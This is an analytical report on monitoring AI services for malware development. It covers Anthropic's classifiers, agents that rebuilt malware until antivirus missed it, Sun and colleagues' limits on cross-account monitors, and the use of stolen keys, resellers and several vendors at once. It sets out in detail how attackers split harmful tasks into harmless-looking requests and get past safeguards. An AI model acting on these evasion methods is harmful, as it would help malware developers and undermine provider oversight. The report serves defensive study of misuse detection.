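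Verizon, the US telecommunications company, included 11 months of the same data in its annual report on data breaches. According to TechTarget, the report found that attackers used AI across 15 techniques, and a post on jcmunera.pages.dev gives 40 or 50 for the most extreme cases. The figure of 15 agrees with Anthropic's median of 16 but does not independently confirm it, because the two analyses share nearly all their accounts.

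### Changes to Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has used the results to update its classifiers so that they detect the highest-risk accounts, and to extend its probes to behaviour that the study associated with high scores. It was also developing ways to detect misuse that ATT&CK does not describe, including long sequences of actions without human input, attacks in which the model picks the next target, and the use of hacking tools connected to Claude. Anthropic also drew on the findings for the live blocks on its most capable models. Its Cyber Verification Program lifts some of these blocks for approved defenders.

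The new detectors suit fast, automated campaigns like GTG-1002. They may be less effective against slow malware development, which has no long autonomous sequence for a monitor to detect.

Professional penetration testers also move through networks and collect passwords, with the client's permission, and they increasingly use AI agents to do it. Signals that separate the worst banned accounts from the rest could therefore flag a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic published no recall or false positive rate for the new detectors, so outsiders cannot tell how it balances catching attackers against flagging legitimate testers.

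The changes will also make any repeat of the study harder to interpret. Classifiers built to catch accounts with high scores should catch more of them, which would raise the average score of next year's bans even if users behaved the same way.

### GTG-20006 and malware rebuilt by agents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group that had automated part of malware development. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its activity consistent with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

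The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the program, repeating this until no product detected it. The group then prepared the new version for use. Its human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

One of the better arguments for publishing what an investigation finds is that antivirus products can then recognise a banned developer's program. Changing the program to avoid detection used to take a skilled person time. If agents can do it automatically, the protection may not last long, at least where it relies on recognising fixed patterns in a file. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can produce them. But the company published no figures for how quickly the agents rebuilt a program or how often the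 new version stayed hidden from products they had not tested it against.

The same routine should be easy to see in the AI service's records. Few programmers ever ask for repeated changes to one program because a security product has flagged it. An account-level monitor could detect this pattern even if each change were only a few ordinary lines of code. Some authorised testers do the same thing to check whether a client's defences work, so the pattern would be a good reason to review an account but a weaker reason to ban it automatically.

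The code may have contained more direct evidence. Microsoft (2026) investigated the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic links to GTG-20006. One of the programs it recovered had full developer comments that referred to Microsoft's detection signatures and explained particular evasion choices. Microsoft thought an AI system might have helped write the program. If those comments passed through a commercial model, a monitor reading the conversation would not have had to infer the program's purpose from harmless-looking pieces. But Microsoft does not identify the model, and Anthropic has not disclosed what first led it to the group.

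It is also unclear how long GTG-20006 used Claude before Anthropic stopped it. Anthropic gives only a single period, December 2025 to August 2026, for all the operations in its September report. Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations from February 2026 and the Wi-Fi attacks from early May, and it described the intrusions as ongoing on 31 July, so the group used some AI system for at least five months. How long its Claude accounts lasted is still unknown, because Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help and does not say which company's models the group used at which time.

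Anthropic says that it chose notable cases for the report and that they are not typical misuse. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Automatic rebuilding could be limited to one well-resourced group, or it could already be common among people who develop malware with AI. The 832-account study can't show which is true, because its technique counts record that someone disguised a program but not whether an agent kept disguising it until it evaded detection.

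## What a provider's request records cannot show, August 2026

Anthropic scores the risk of each account separately, so it can underrate a malware developer who spreads work across accounts that the company cannot connect. In an August 2026 preprint, Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University examine how well any cross-account monitor could detect such a developer, even with unlimited computing power and a complete record of every request. They conclude that for some tasks, the record lacks the information the monitor needs.

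*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) had already argued that checking whether each answer is permissible misses the harm that comes from combining answers. Sun and colleagues also ask who combines them.

### Linkable groups and access coalitions

The service can identify linkable groups from evidence such as accounts, timing and network routing. But whether anyone ends up with working malware depends on access coalitions, the people or groups that can bring the answers together.

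A malware developer with three unconnected accounts is one access coalition but three linkable groups. The opposite can happen when a company sends all its customers' requests through one API account without identifying the customers. Those requests form one linkable group, which may contain hundreds of access coalitions.

### Three requests with two explanations

Suppose three accounts each send one request. The first is for code that goes through the folders on a disk, the second is for code that encrypts a file, and the third is for code that reports progress to a server. One person may be collecting all three answers to build ransomware, or a student, a backup developer and a system administrator who don't know each other may each have wanted one piece of code.

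The service's records can be identical in both cases, down to the wording, order and timing of the requests, so a monitor that relies on them makes the same decisions in both. Blocking B stops the ransomware in one case but turns away a harmless backup developer in the other. Allowing every request avoids that mistake but helps to build the ransomware. The service cannot learn from the result either, because any combining happens outside it.

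Further analysis of the same records would not distinguish the two cases, because embeddings, summaries, classifier scores, a model's activations and even its draft replies all derive from the requests. Better versions of Clio or Google's probes might identify more reliably what A, B and C are useful for, but they still could not show whether one person has all three answers.

This argument alone proves only that the service cannot be certain, and services routinely act on probabilities. If the three accounts had all opened that morning and sent their requests within ten minutes, it would be fairly likely that one person controlled them. Sun and colleagues accept that accounts, wording and timing can provide such hints, and their ideal monitor can use all three. They need a stronger assumption to calculate what must be given up for protection.

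### The cost of stopping one attempt

The stronger assumption is that nothing in the record distinguishes the attacker's request from harmless requests for the same function, which Sun and colleagues call matched controls. The answers to matched controls would be just as useful to the attacker, but the people who receive them aren't combining them into anything harmful.

Suppose 10 harmless users ask for A, 20 ask for B and 30 ask for C, and an attacker who needs all three asks for each once. The provider receives 11 requests for A, and each is equally likely to be the attacker's. Blocking all 11 stops the attack and turns away 10 harmless users. Blocking each with a probability of one-half stops the attack half the time and turns away five harmless users on average. Either way, the provider turns away an average of 10 harmless users for each attack it stops. Blocking B or C instead would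 turn away more harmless users for each attack stopped.

Adding up the cheapest cost for every task that the service wants to prevent gives *D*, the number of harmless requests it must block to stop them all. If *B* is the number it expects to block, the best possible result is

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

A service could reach this limit by choosing at random, once per attack campaign, whether to block the cheapest function for every task, with probability *B*/*D*, or to block nothing. No company would want to run this policy, but no monitor can do better under the assumption.

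The test data contain 91 tasks and 11,393 matched harmless requests, and *D* is 1,998. A service that may block at most 1% of the matched requests can block about 114 of them, which gives

1 − 114/1,998 ≈ 94%.

| Share of matched harmless requests blocked | Number blocked | Lowest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 114 | 94% |
| 5% | 570 | 71% |
| 10% | 1,139 | 43% |
| 17.54% | 1,998 | 0% |

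Blocking one function per task would make 17.54% of the matched requests fail. Each task needs about four functions on average, which might suggest a share of about a quarter, but the share is lower because the service can choose the function that the fewest harmless users want. If ten times as many harmless users asked for every function, the share would stay the same, but ten times as many requests would fail.

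These percentages refer only to requests for the same functions, which may be a tiny part of a service's traffic. In one of the simulated streams, such requests made up 0.061% of harmless requests. A monitor that could identify exactly which function each request was for could stop every attack in that stream by blocking 0.0155% of all harmless requests, or about one in 6,500, which many companies would probably accept.

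Sun and colleagues warn that this way of counting can make a monitor seem less disruptive than it is. About a quarter of the harmless requests for those functions would still fail, and counting unrelated traffic doesn't help the programmers who made them. The stream also covered only 23 forbidden tasks, while a real service would want to prevent many more. A company should look at both percentages, because a monitor with a low overall failure rate can still be nearly unusable for a small group of programmers.

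### When harmless users are recognisable

The trade-off improves a lot if harmless requests for a function keep coming from groups that the service recognises and the attacker's request does not. For example, if most requests for file-encryption code come from the same few software companies every month, the service can block the first such request from any group it hasn't seen before, and allow later ones once it has recognised the group. Each harmless group then has only one request blocked, which becomes a smaller share of its requests as it sends more.

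Sun and colleagues used the same requests to calculate what share must be blocked to stop every attack under two extreme assumptions about how harmless users are grouped. When all the harmless requests for a function came from one stable group, stopping every attack required blocking about 0.80% of the matched requests, or one for each of the 91 tasks. When every harmless user appeared in a new group, as the attacker did, it required blocking the full 17.54%.

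Real services presumably fall between these extremes. The researchers randomly divided the harmless requests among groups in 800 ways, keeping the 1% cap. The median attack success was 80%, and 90% of results were between 36% and 91%. With a coarser kind of grouping, stopping every attack affected a median of only about 0.07% of the matched requests. Protection could therefore affect very few requests or be nearly impossible, depending on how harmless users are spread over accounts, which public data do not show. An AI company could partly measure this spread from its own records by checking how many of the harmless requests for sensitive functions come from long-standing customers.

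A rule that relies on recognising groups also burdens newcomers. A student who opens an account for a security course would look just like the attacker, while the rule would hardly affect an established company.

### The tests of ten policies

To build realistic cases, Sun and colleagues started with 491 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole, a smaller model couldn't complete it alone, and the AI service answered two to six separate requests whose combined answers passed automatic tests. 262 tasks qualified. The others failed because some of the code didn't work or the pieces didn't fit together, so splitting a task is far from certain to succeed even without a monitor.

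The researchers then had models write harmless requests for the same functions, in different languages, settings and tones. They kept a request only if the answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. For 91 tasks, every necessary function had at least ten such requests. They took the unrelated traffic from real conversations with chatbots.

In the tests, the researchers kept the wording of the requests fixed and rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so a monitor could not succeed just by recognising the style of the requests written for the attack.

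One of the ten policies used no monitor. The others were two stateless classifiers, six stateful monitors, and one monitor with an exact list of which request provides which function. No real service has such a list. The stateful monitors included adapted versions of TwinGate (Sun and colleagues' own monitor from April) and the online monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May. The caps let a policy block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

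The researchers set each monitor's thresholds on separate tasks, then tested the monitor on 21 tasks similar to the training tasks and 23 from families that were new to all the monitors. The results are for an attacker who makes each request once.

| Policy | Similar tasks: attacks that succeeded | Similar tasks: matched requests blocked | New tasks: attacks that succeeded | New tasks: matched requests blocked |
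|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Online cluster monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
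| Neutral notes on each request, judged together | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known functions | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact list of functions, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy both stopped the attacks and stayed within the caps. The running-summary monitor came closest on the similar tasks, but it stopped only about one attack in 40. On the new tasks it stopped nearly all of the attacks but also blocked almost two-thirds of the matched harmless requests. Several monitors show zero blocked requests because the researchers found no useful threshold for them within the caps and so chose a setting that blocked nothing.

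Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of the poor results on new tasks. Even when Sun and colleagues used the new tasks to pick the best thresholds afterwards, attack success was 96% if a monitor could block at most 1% of matched requests, and 60% if it could block at most 10%. Attack success reached zero only when a monitor blocked 65% of matched requests.

The monitor with the exact list gives the clearest evidence that the missing information is who received the answers. When it kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, and the attacker's requests came from separate groups, it blocked nothing and every attack succeeded. A version that also had a record of who received the answers would stop every attack without blocking any harmless request. All three versions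 have exact information about what each request is for, so the difference in results comes entirely from the information about who has the answers.

Some of the blocking under the single record happens because the monitor must decide on each request immediately. The live monitor blocked about 22% of the matched requests, working without information about which combinations were still to come. A monitor that could look ahead to the end of the same stream would have blocked about 17%.

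In a separate test of whether the benchmark could detect a working defence, two monitors did well against a single attempt. Averaged over the settings where they blocked no more than 1% of matched requests, the word-pattern classifier cut the attack success rate to about 9% and the function-matching monitor cut it to zero. Sun and colleagues also show, in theory and in their tests, that repeated attempts weaken protection further.

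### How far to trust the results

Rotating the attacker's role is a fair test of the theory, but it also builds in the theory's main assumption. If any of the matched requests may be the attacker's, a monitor that judges their wording can hardly block that one more often than the others. When the researchers tried 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, the monitors typically blocked attack requests at 1.03 times the rate of matched harmless ones. The design alone would produce a ratio close to this, so the result is not independent evidence that real malware developers' requests look like everyone else's.

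The monitors also had practical handicaps. Four of them, including the adapted online monitor, used a model with 2 billion parameters because a larger one would have cost too much to run, and they read at most 400 characters of each request. Every matched harmless request began with a long stock introduction, so the part that said what the user wanted came after the 400-character limit in all but three of the 2,491 used for testing. The adapted TwinGate read only about 4% of a typical request.

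Sun and colleagues found these faults themselves and ran further tests. Without the introduction, no monitor could reliably tell the requests written for the attack from the matched ones. A repaired TwinGate still blocked nothing within the caps. The attack success rates in the table appear to come from the original runs, so they are poor evidence of what a well-built monitor with a stronger model could do. The mathematics and the monitor with the exact list deserve more weight, since neither depends on how well a model reads.

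The assumption may not fit all malware, because it requires harmless users to want every function the attacker needs. If no harmless user asks for one of those functions, the service can block it without refusing any of them, and *D* for that task is zero. More than half of the shared passages in the old malware source code that Calleja and colleagues studied were openly malicious, so some malware projects probably contain such a function. But blocking a function can do harm even if few harmless users want it. Authorised testers ask for much of the same code, and a service that blocked it would turn them away.

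The 91 tasks are unusually hard for a monitor because the researchers required at least ten harmless versions of every request. They don't know how often real projects meet that condition. The number of these matched requests also affected the results. On the new tasks, the running-summary monitor held attack success to about 40% when there was one matched request for each attack request. When there were nearly twelve, every monitor that stayed within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed.

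The formula also assumes that each request counts towards only one forbidden task. This slightly overstates the defender's difficulty, because blocking a widely useful function could disrupt several tasks. Letting tasks share 80% of their functions reduced the figure for full protection from 17.5% to 13.4%, which is still far above 1%.

### Why the May monitor did better

In May the online monitor caught 66% to 87% of distributed attacks, but in August an adapted version caught none. The handicaps explain some of the difference, but the monitors also had different tasks in the two tests.

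| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | Ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions | Requests for the attacker's functions, plus ordinary requests |
| Model that judged the evidence | GPT-4.1 mini | A model with 2 billion parameters |
| An attack counted as stopped if | The monitor refused any harmful request | The attacker lacked at least one necessary function |
| Wrongful blocks | 1.5–4.3% of harmless conversations in the reported results | Capped at 1% of matched and 0.5% of unrelated requests |

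The harmless traffic is probably the most important difference between the May and August tests. In May the monitor had to pick out pieces of a cyberattack from the requests of people fixing software and browsing the web. Five of the eight scoring methods in the August test could do something similar, separating relevant requests from unrelated ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. But they could not separate the attacker's requests from harmless requests for the same functions, where their AUC was between 0.49 and 0.54 once the stock introduction was removed. The May test contained few harmless requests of that kind, so it hardly measured this ability.

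The pieces of each May attack also shared a target, which made them easier to group. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps catch distributed misuse but does not solve the problem, which is consistent with the August result. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had an even easier starting point, because they received each conversation already joined together.

A better method of finding related requests would help, but it would not show whether the same person sent them. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small embedding model to retrieve earlier requests that serve the same hidden purpose, even when their subjects differ, and it did this better than much larger general-purpose models. Their example is a robotics project split into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The model might correctly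 find that the three questions fit together, but they could still come from one robot builder or from three people with unrelated projects.

This is another reason to use cross-account monitors to start investigations rather than to refuse requests. Automatically refusing a request based on a cluster alone would mean guessing who has the answers.

Sun and colleagues also suggest a better standard for claims about such monitors. Researchers should report which requests a monitor combines and why those requests are likely to share an owner. They should include harmless users who want the same functions, and measure how the results change when new identities are easy to get. Most published tests of stateful monitors would need more work to meet this standard.

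### Evidence from outside the record

Sun and colleagues leave several remedies open but test none. Some would give the service new information about who has the answers, and others would limit what a person can do by combining those answers.

Reliably linking accounts is the most direct way to detect malware development spread across them. If a service knew that three accounts belonged to one person, it could treat their requests as one project. Many of the necessary records already exist. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how companies control models in use, reports that Amazon's Bedrock service identifies each customer and can keep an audit log. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 90 days, or for 60 under separate terms that cover some powerful models, including Claude Mythos.

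These records identify customers, and a customer may be a whole company rather than one person. A 30-day log would hold only part of a malware project that lasted months, unless the service kept records longer for accounts already under investigation. Even perfect identity checks would not reveal every access coalition, because three people with verified accounts can share the answers they receive. Verification should help more against a developer who works alone, but existing schemes would probably not cover the individual requests in these tests, which the service would answer for anyone.

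Placing a burden on each new identity would make it harder to spread a project over many accounts. Sun and colleagues mention payment, reputation and limits on the number of requests. A fee would have to be high to deter people who earn money from malware. A developer who needed four accounts at $20 each would pay $80, while the ransomware seller GTG-5004 charged at least $400 for a single copy. A $20 fee might also keep out students. Fees should work better against operations that need hundreds of accounts, or against people who keep returning after bans.

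Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce the burden on harmless users. In principle, they let a person prove a fact about themselves, such as having no other account, without giving the service their name. That would help researchers who have good reasons not to send an AI company their passport, but it would also leave investigators with less information if the account later turned out to belong to a malware developer.

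A service can limit harm without identifying anyone by restricting an AI agent's tools. For example, it could allow the agent to run code only in an isolated environment, or only on systems the user has permission to test. This is promising against campaigns such as GTG-1002, in which the agent carried out the attack itself. It does less against malware development, because the user wants the code itself and can copy it.

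Giving weaker answers is another option, but some evidence suggests it is unreliable. Liao and colleagues had eight models answer the separate parts of 600 harmful requests, then combined each model's answers. GPT-5.2 partially refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but its combined answers were still competitive with the others' when language models rated how helpful they were. DeepSeek's model, which refused 11% of the questions outright, did comparatively badly. Clearly refusing one necessary part may therefore protect more people than giving several partial answers, though it also does more harm when the user is innocent.

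The remaining remedy is evidence of how people use the answers, and the most convincing would be the finished program. If security companies found malware containing pieces of code that a service had written for three accounts, the service would have good reason to think that someone had combined those answers. It could then investigate the three accounts together, including any that had looked harmless. Malware samples turned up on VirusTotal in several of the published cases, such as ScopeCreep.

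Matching finished malware to code the service generated would work only if the service had kept that code and could still recognise it after the developer edited it. Widely used code would produce false matches, because two people can receive almost the same function for different reasons. The evidence also comes only after the malware exists and may already have victims. But a finished program can show that the same person or group had all the pieces, which another classifier reading the same requests cannot.

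## Stolen keys, other vendors and open models

The limits that Sun and colleagues calculated apply even to a service that records every request and the account that sent it. In practice, the person using an account may have stolen it or rented it from a reseller. Part of a malware project may also be developed on another company's service, or on the developer's own computer, where no AI company has a record of it.

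### Requests sent on stolen keys

A program that uses Claude or ChatGPT sends an API key, a secret string of characters that the service uses to identify which account to charge. Anyone with a copy of the key can send requests as that customer. After a person logs in, their browser stores a similar secret called a session token. A thief who copies the token can skip the password and any second login step.

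Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a collection of stolen data released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of unexpired session tokens. Okta sells login security, so it benefits when people worry about such theft. But the trade is probably larger than this one collection, because criminals give some data away to attract paying subscribers, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*.

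Anthropic explains in its September 2026 report that criminals can sell a stolen key, use the service at the owner's expense, and hide their identity, because the service attributes their activity to the owner. The keys in the report came from Anthropic's customers, many of whom had accidentally left them in public code, apps or websites.

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The campaign lasted a month and used only stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between keys, and the requests blended in with the owners' requests. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for websites, and also had other tools, including a hidden program for controlling a victim's web server. The attacks breached at least 14 of 42 targets.

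GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They stole keys for AI services from companies they had broken into and used one key for about three weeks. During that time they attacked other organisations, and one member kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards. Another group, the Russian-speaking GTG-50020, switched automatically to a victim's keys whenever it obtained them. Its later requests would then appear in the victim's account history, separate from its earlier ones.

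### What theft does to an account's history

Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot sends 10,000 requests a day on one key, and a thief using the same key adds 100. The thief's requests are about 1% of the account's activity, so a summary of typical use could leave them out. A monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests, like the one Brown and colleagues tested in 2025, would be more likely to catch them, but it would then flag the company rather than the thief.

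The owner's past requests can also help expose the theft. If a company has used a key for a year to answer questions about parcel deliveries, and the same key is suddenly used to debug code that reads browser passwords, an investigator has good reason to suspect theft before deciding whether the code is malware. This would work less well if the owner were a security firm, whose ordinary requests look more like the thief's.

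Banning the account that a stolen key belongs to would punish the victim of the theft and might shut down a product that many people use. Cancelling the key does less damage, but GTG-50029 had several keys, so cancelling one might not have stopped it. Anthropic also describes criminals who posed as an AI service and infected their customers' computers with malware. The malware kept sending them new logins after the old ones had been reset, so a new key would be safe only once the owner had removed the malware.

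A stolen key also makes verification weaker evidence, because the identity check applied to the key's owner. A thief using a key from a verified penetration-testing firm could face fewer blocks and have a believable reason to ask for exploits. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed.

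### Resellers and their customers

Some people pay a reseller instead of handling stolen keys themselves. The reseller passes their requests to the AI service through accounts it has bought, stolen or registered under false identities. Resellers attract people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, people who want a discount, and people who want to hide.

One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic noticed the account through a grant application for virus research, which one customer had drafted in about an hour. A risk score for the account would not have described any actual person. In the terms used earlier, the account was one linkable group containing many access coalitions.

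Resellers can also scatter one person's requests over many accounts. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day. If Moonshot distributed requests at random, a customer's consecutive requests would almost never have come from the same account. A malware developer who thought they were using Kimi could have had a project spread over hundreds of Claude accounts.

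These are one company's accusations against a competitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing has rejected related claims in a US intelligence advisory. But any reseller that rotates accounts would make monitoring difficult in the same way.

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also installed a program that stole the customers' Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers. A customer's Anthropic account might therefore be full of strangers' requests, while the customer's own requests went to another service without their knowledge. An investigator who assumed that the owner had made the requests in the account would misattribute nearly all of them.

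Bans mostly disrupt the reseller, and only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform on subscriptions registered to new identities. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. A malware developer who buys access from a reseller might notice only a short interruption.

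Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together. This is better than closing accounts one at a time, but if the organisation is a reseller, Anthropic would still have to work out which of the reseller's customers was building malware, and the reseller may have the only record of that.

### When several AI companies each have a part

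Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. For example, someone can give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker, less guarded one.

For malware, this division leaves the strong model's developer with the least suspicious requests. In the earlier illustration, five linked requests raised the probability that a user was building malware to 2.4%. If two of the five go to one company and three to another, the probability is 0.09% based on the first company's requests and 0.27% based on the second's. These figures assume that the requests are equally suspicious, but the company with the better monitors may get the two that reveal least.

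Companies have found people using several models, though the best-documented cases involve propaganda and fraud. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work, and gave the example of a Chinese influence operation that also used DeepSeek and Qwen models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the operators later asked it to improve status reports on the same campaign. OpenAI learned from those requests that the campaign had continued. A malware developer has less reason to bring a finished program back to ChatGPT.

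The dating-app fraud that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 shows how little evidence each company may have. Claude wrote the messages that more than 4,700 invented people exchanged with at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April 2026. Another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model made profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic nevertheless worked out what the other models were doing and told their developers.

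The evidence on malware is less complete. In October 2025 OpenAI could not confirm whether the Chinese-language malware group had carried out the automation it was researching for DeepSeek or, if it had, which model it used. In the Korean-language case, OpenAI had conversations about malware development and Trellix had found malware in a similar campaign, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced that malware. The same people could have been behind both, but the records were not enough to connect the code.

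Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an exploit that criminals planned to use on a large scale. It used a previously unknown flaw to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google had the finished exploit but no record of a conversation with an AI model. Its investigators were highly confident that a model had helped, partly because the code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They didn't think the model was Google's own, Gemini. Another company might have had the conversation in its logs, or the criminals might have run a model on their own computers.

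People also choose services by how strict their safeguards are. Anthropic says that researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, gave up trying to copy the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. The researchers were training a model, but a malware developer could make the same choice. A company that improves its monitor may therefore see less malware development only because the developers have moved to other services.

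Switching can also remove useful evidence. The covert platform for life scientists had a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, and its developer later tested that these requests never reached Claude. If a malware developer did the same, the first vendor would have no refused requests, such as those for keyloggers in OpenAI's October 2025 case, to make later ones look suspicious.

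### Models that nobody monitors

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer has no account to ban or conversations to review. The developer also cannot later add a classifier to that copy or withdraw it. How much this matters depends on what the model can do.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. On that estimate, a monitor that stops someone from getting help in January might only delay them until summer. But the average gap is a poor guide to any one project, because someone writing a simple password stealer, for example, only needs a model that can do that task, even if better models exist.

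A more demanding project may still need a monitored model for some of its parts. Suppose a piece of malware has 20 components and a local model can write 10 of them, so the developer needs help elsewhere with the other 10. If a later local model can write 16, the developer needs the monitored service for only four, and the same monitor has far less evidence to work with. Those four will be the most difficult components, but not necessarily the most incriminating. For example, fixing a fault in network code may be harder than writing a payment notice but less incriminating.

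Several people in Anthropic's report kept using Claude despite refusals. One, an Iranian malware developer called GTG-30006, used free accounts across 16 organisations registered on Claude, each with a single user. The malware was designed to spy on people in Iran and could record keystrokes, take screenshots and extract browser passwords. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread it over smaller sessions. The developer presumably found this easier than running a local model, or got better code from Claude.

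This is one of the few published cases of someone splitting malware development across accounts, and it supports keeping monitors on commercial services. It can't show how many malware developers have moved to local models, because Anthropic has no records of those who left. The trade in stolen keys is somewhat better evidence of demand for commercial models, since criminals buy the keys even though free alternatives exist, but some buyers may want the convenience more than the capability.

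Other people use both hosted and local models. A consultant whom Anthropic calls GTG-50027 used Claude to design and program a national surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban interrupted the consultant's work but did not affect the system. Malware usually depends even less on the service used to write it, because the finished program needs no model.

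A vendor may be able to disrupt malware that queries its model while running. PROMPTSPY, an Android program described by Google Threat Intelligence Group, sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google could therefore disable the accounts and other assets that the program's operators relied on. However, the operators could remotely give the program a new Gemini key, and a similar program that used a local model wouldn't depend on Google.

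Banning accounts on commercial services may also affect how good local models become. Anthropic says Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its Qwen models, a family that includes open-weight ones. It adds that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way, but some dangerous cyber capabilities can. If this is right, closing those accounts slows the improvement of models that nobody monitors. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying Claude, so independent measurements would be more persuasive.

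### What the companies share

When one company identifies a threat actor, it can tell the others what to look for. In June 2025 OpenAI said it was only one part of the AI world and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that added to what was known. Companies also share information privately.

| Case | What the company shared | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | OpenAI told Anthropic about an operation that had returned to ChatGPT | Anthropic found and removed an account |
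| Dating-app fraud (GTG-15001) | Anthropic told other AI developers how their models were involved, and gave app details to Apple and Google | None |
| Covert platform for life scientists | Anthropic gave its findings to affected AI developers and governments | Partners helped take down the relay networks; the operator returned within days |
| Russian-speaking malware developer, October 2025 | OpenAI gave indicators to industry partners | None |
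| Exploit for the administration tool | Google told the software's maker about the flaw | Google thinks it may have prevented the attack |

The Kenyan case is the clearest example of two AI companies working together successfully. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to someone producing political posts in batches of 50. Neither company had to share its customers' conversations in bulk, because OpenAI already knew what kind of operation it was looking for.

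OpenAI also gave authorities details of a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, as Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reported in October 2026. Police and intelligence agencies can sometimes obtain payment or network records that an AI company can't, so they may be better able to find the person behind a reseller.

In most of these cases, the companies call the recipients "industry partners" or "authorities" without naming them. They appear to share information directly with these organisations, rather than through a common body with published rules on what members must report and how quickly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company would usually recognise a malware developer banned by another company.

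A more basic limit of sharing is that it starts after one company has become suspicious. It helps companies follow a known threat actor to other services, but it is much less helpful for discovering a malware project when each company sees only harmless-looking pieces, because none of them has a reason to contact the others.

The companies could pool all their requests and run one cross-account monitor over them, but each would then see its competitors' customer data, including unreleased products and flaws that clients hadn't fixed. Privacy law and customer contracts would probably prohibit much of this sharing. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to turn away the same customers may look like a boycott. The pooled records would still have the gap that Sun and colleagues identified, because matching requests from three companies doesn't show that one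 person has the answers.

A narrower arrangement would share only identifiers from confirmed cases, such as an internet domain, an email address or the characteristics of a malicious file. This is much easier to justify, but resellers and stolen keys make some identifiers misleading. If a company reported an account whose stolen key was used to request malware, the account's owner could lose access to several AI services at once. A wrongly banned penetration tester would have the same problem. Shared warnings should therefore prompt the receiving company to investigate, and the sending company should be able to correct them.

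### Keys, resellers and infected computers

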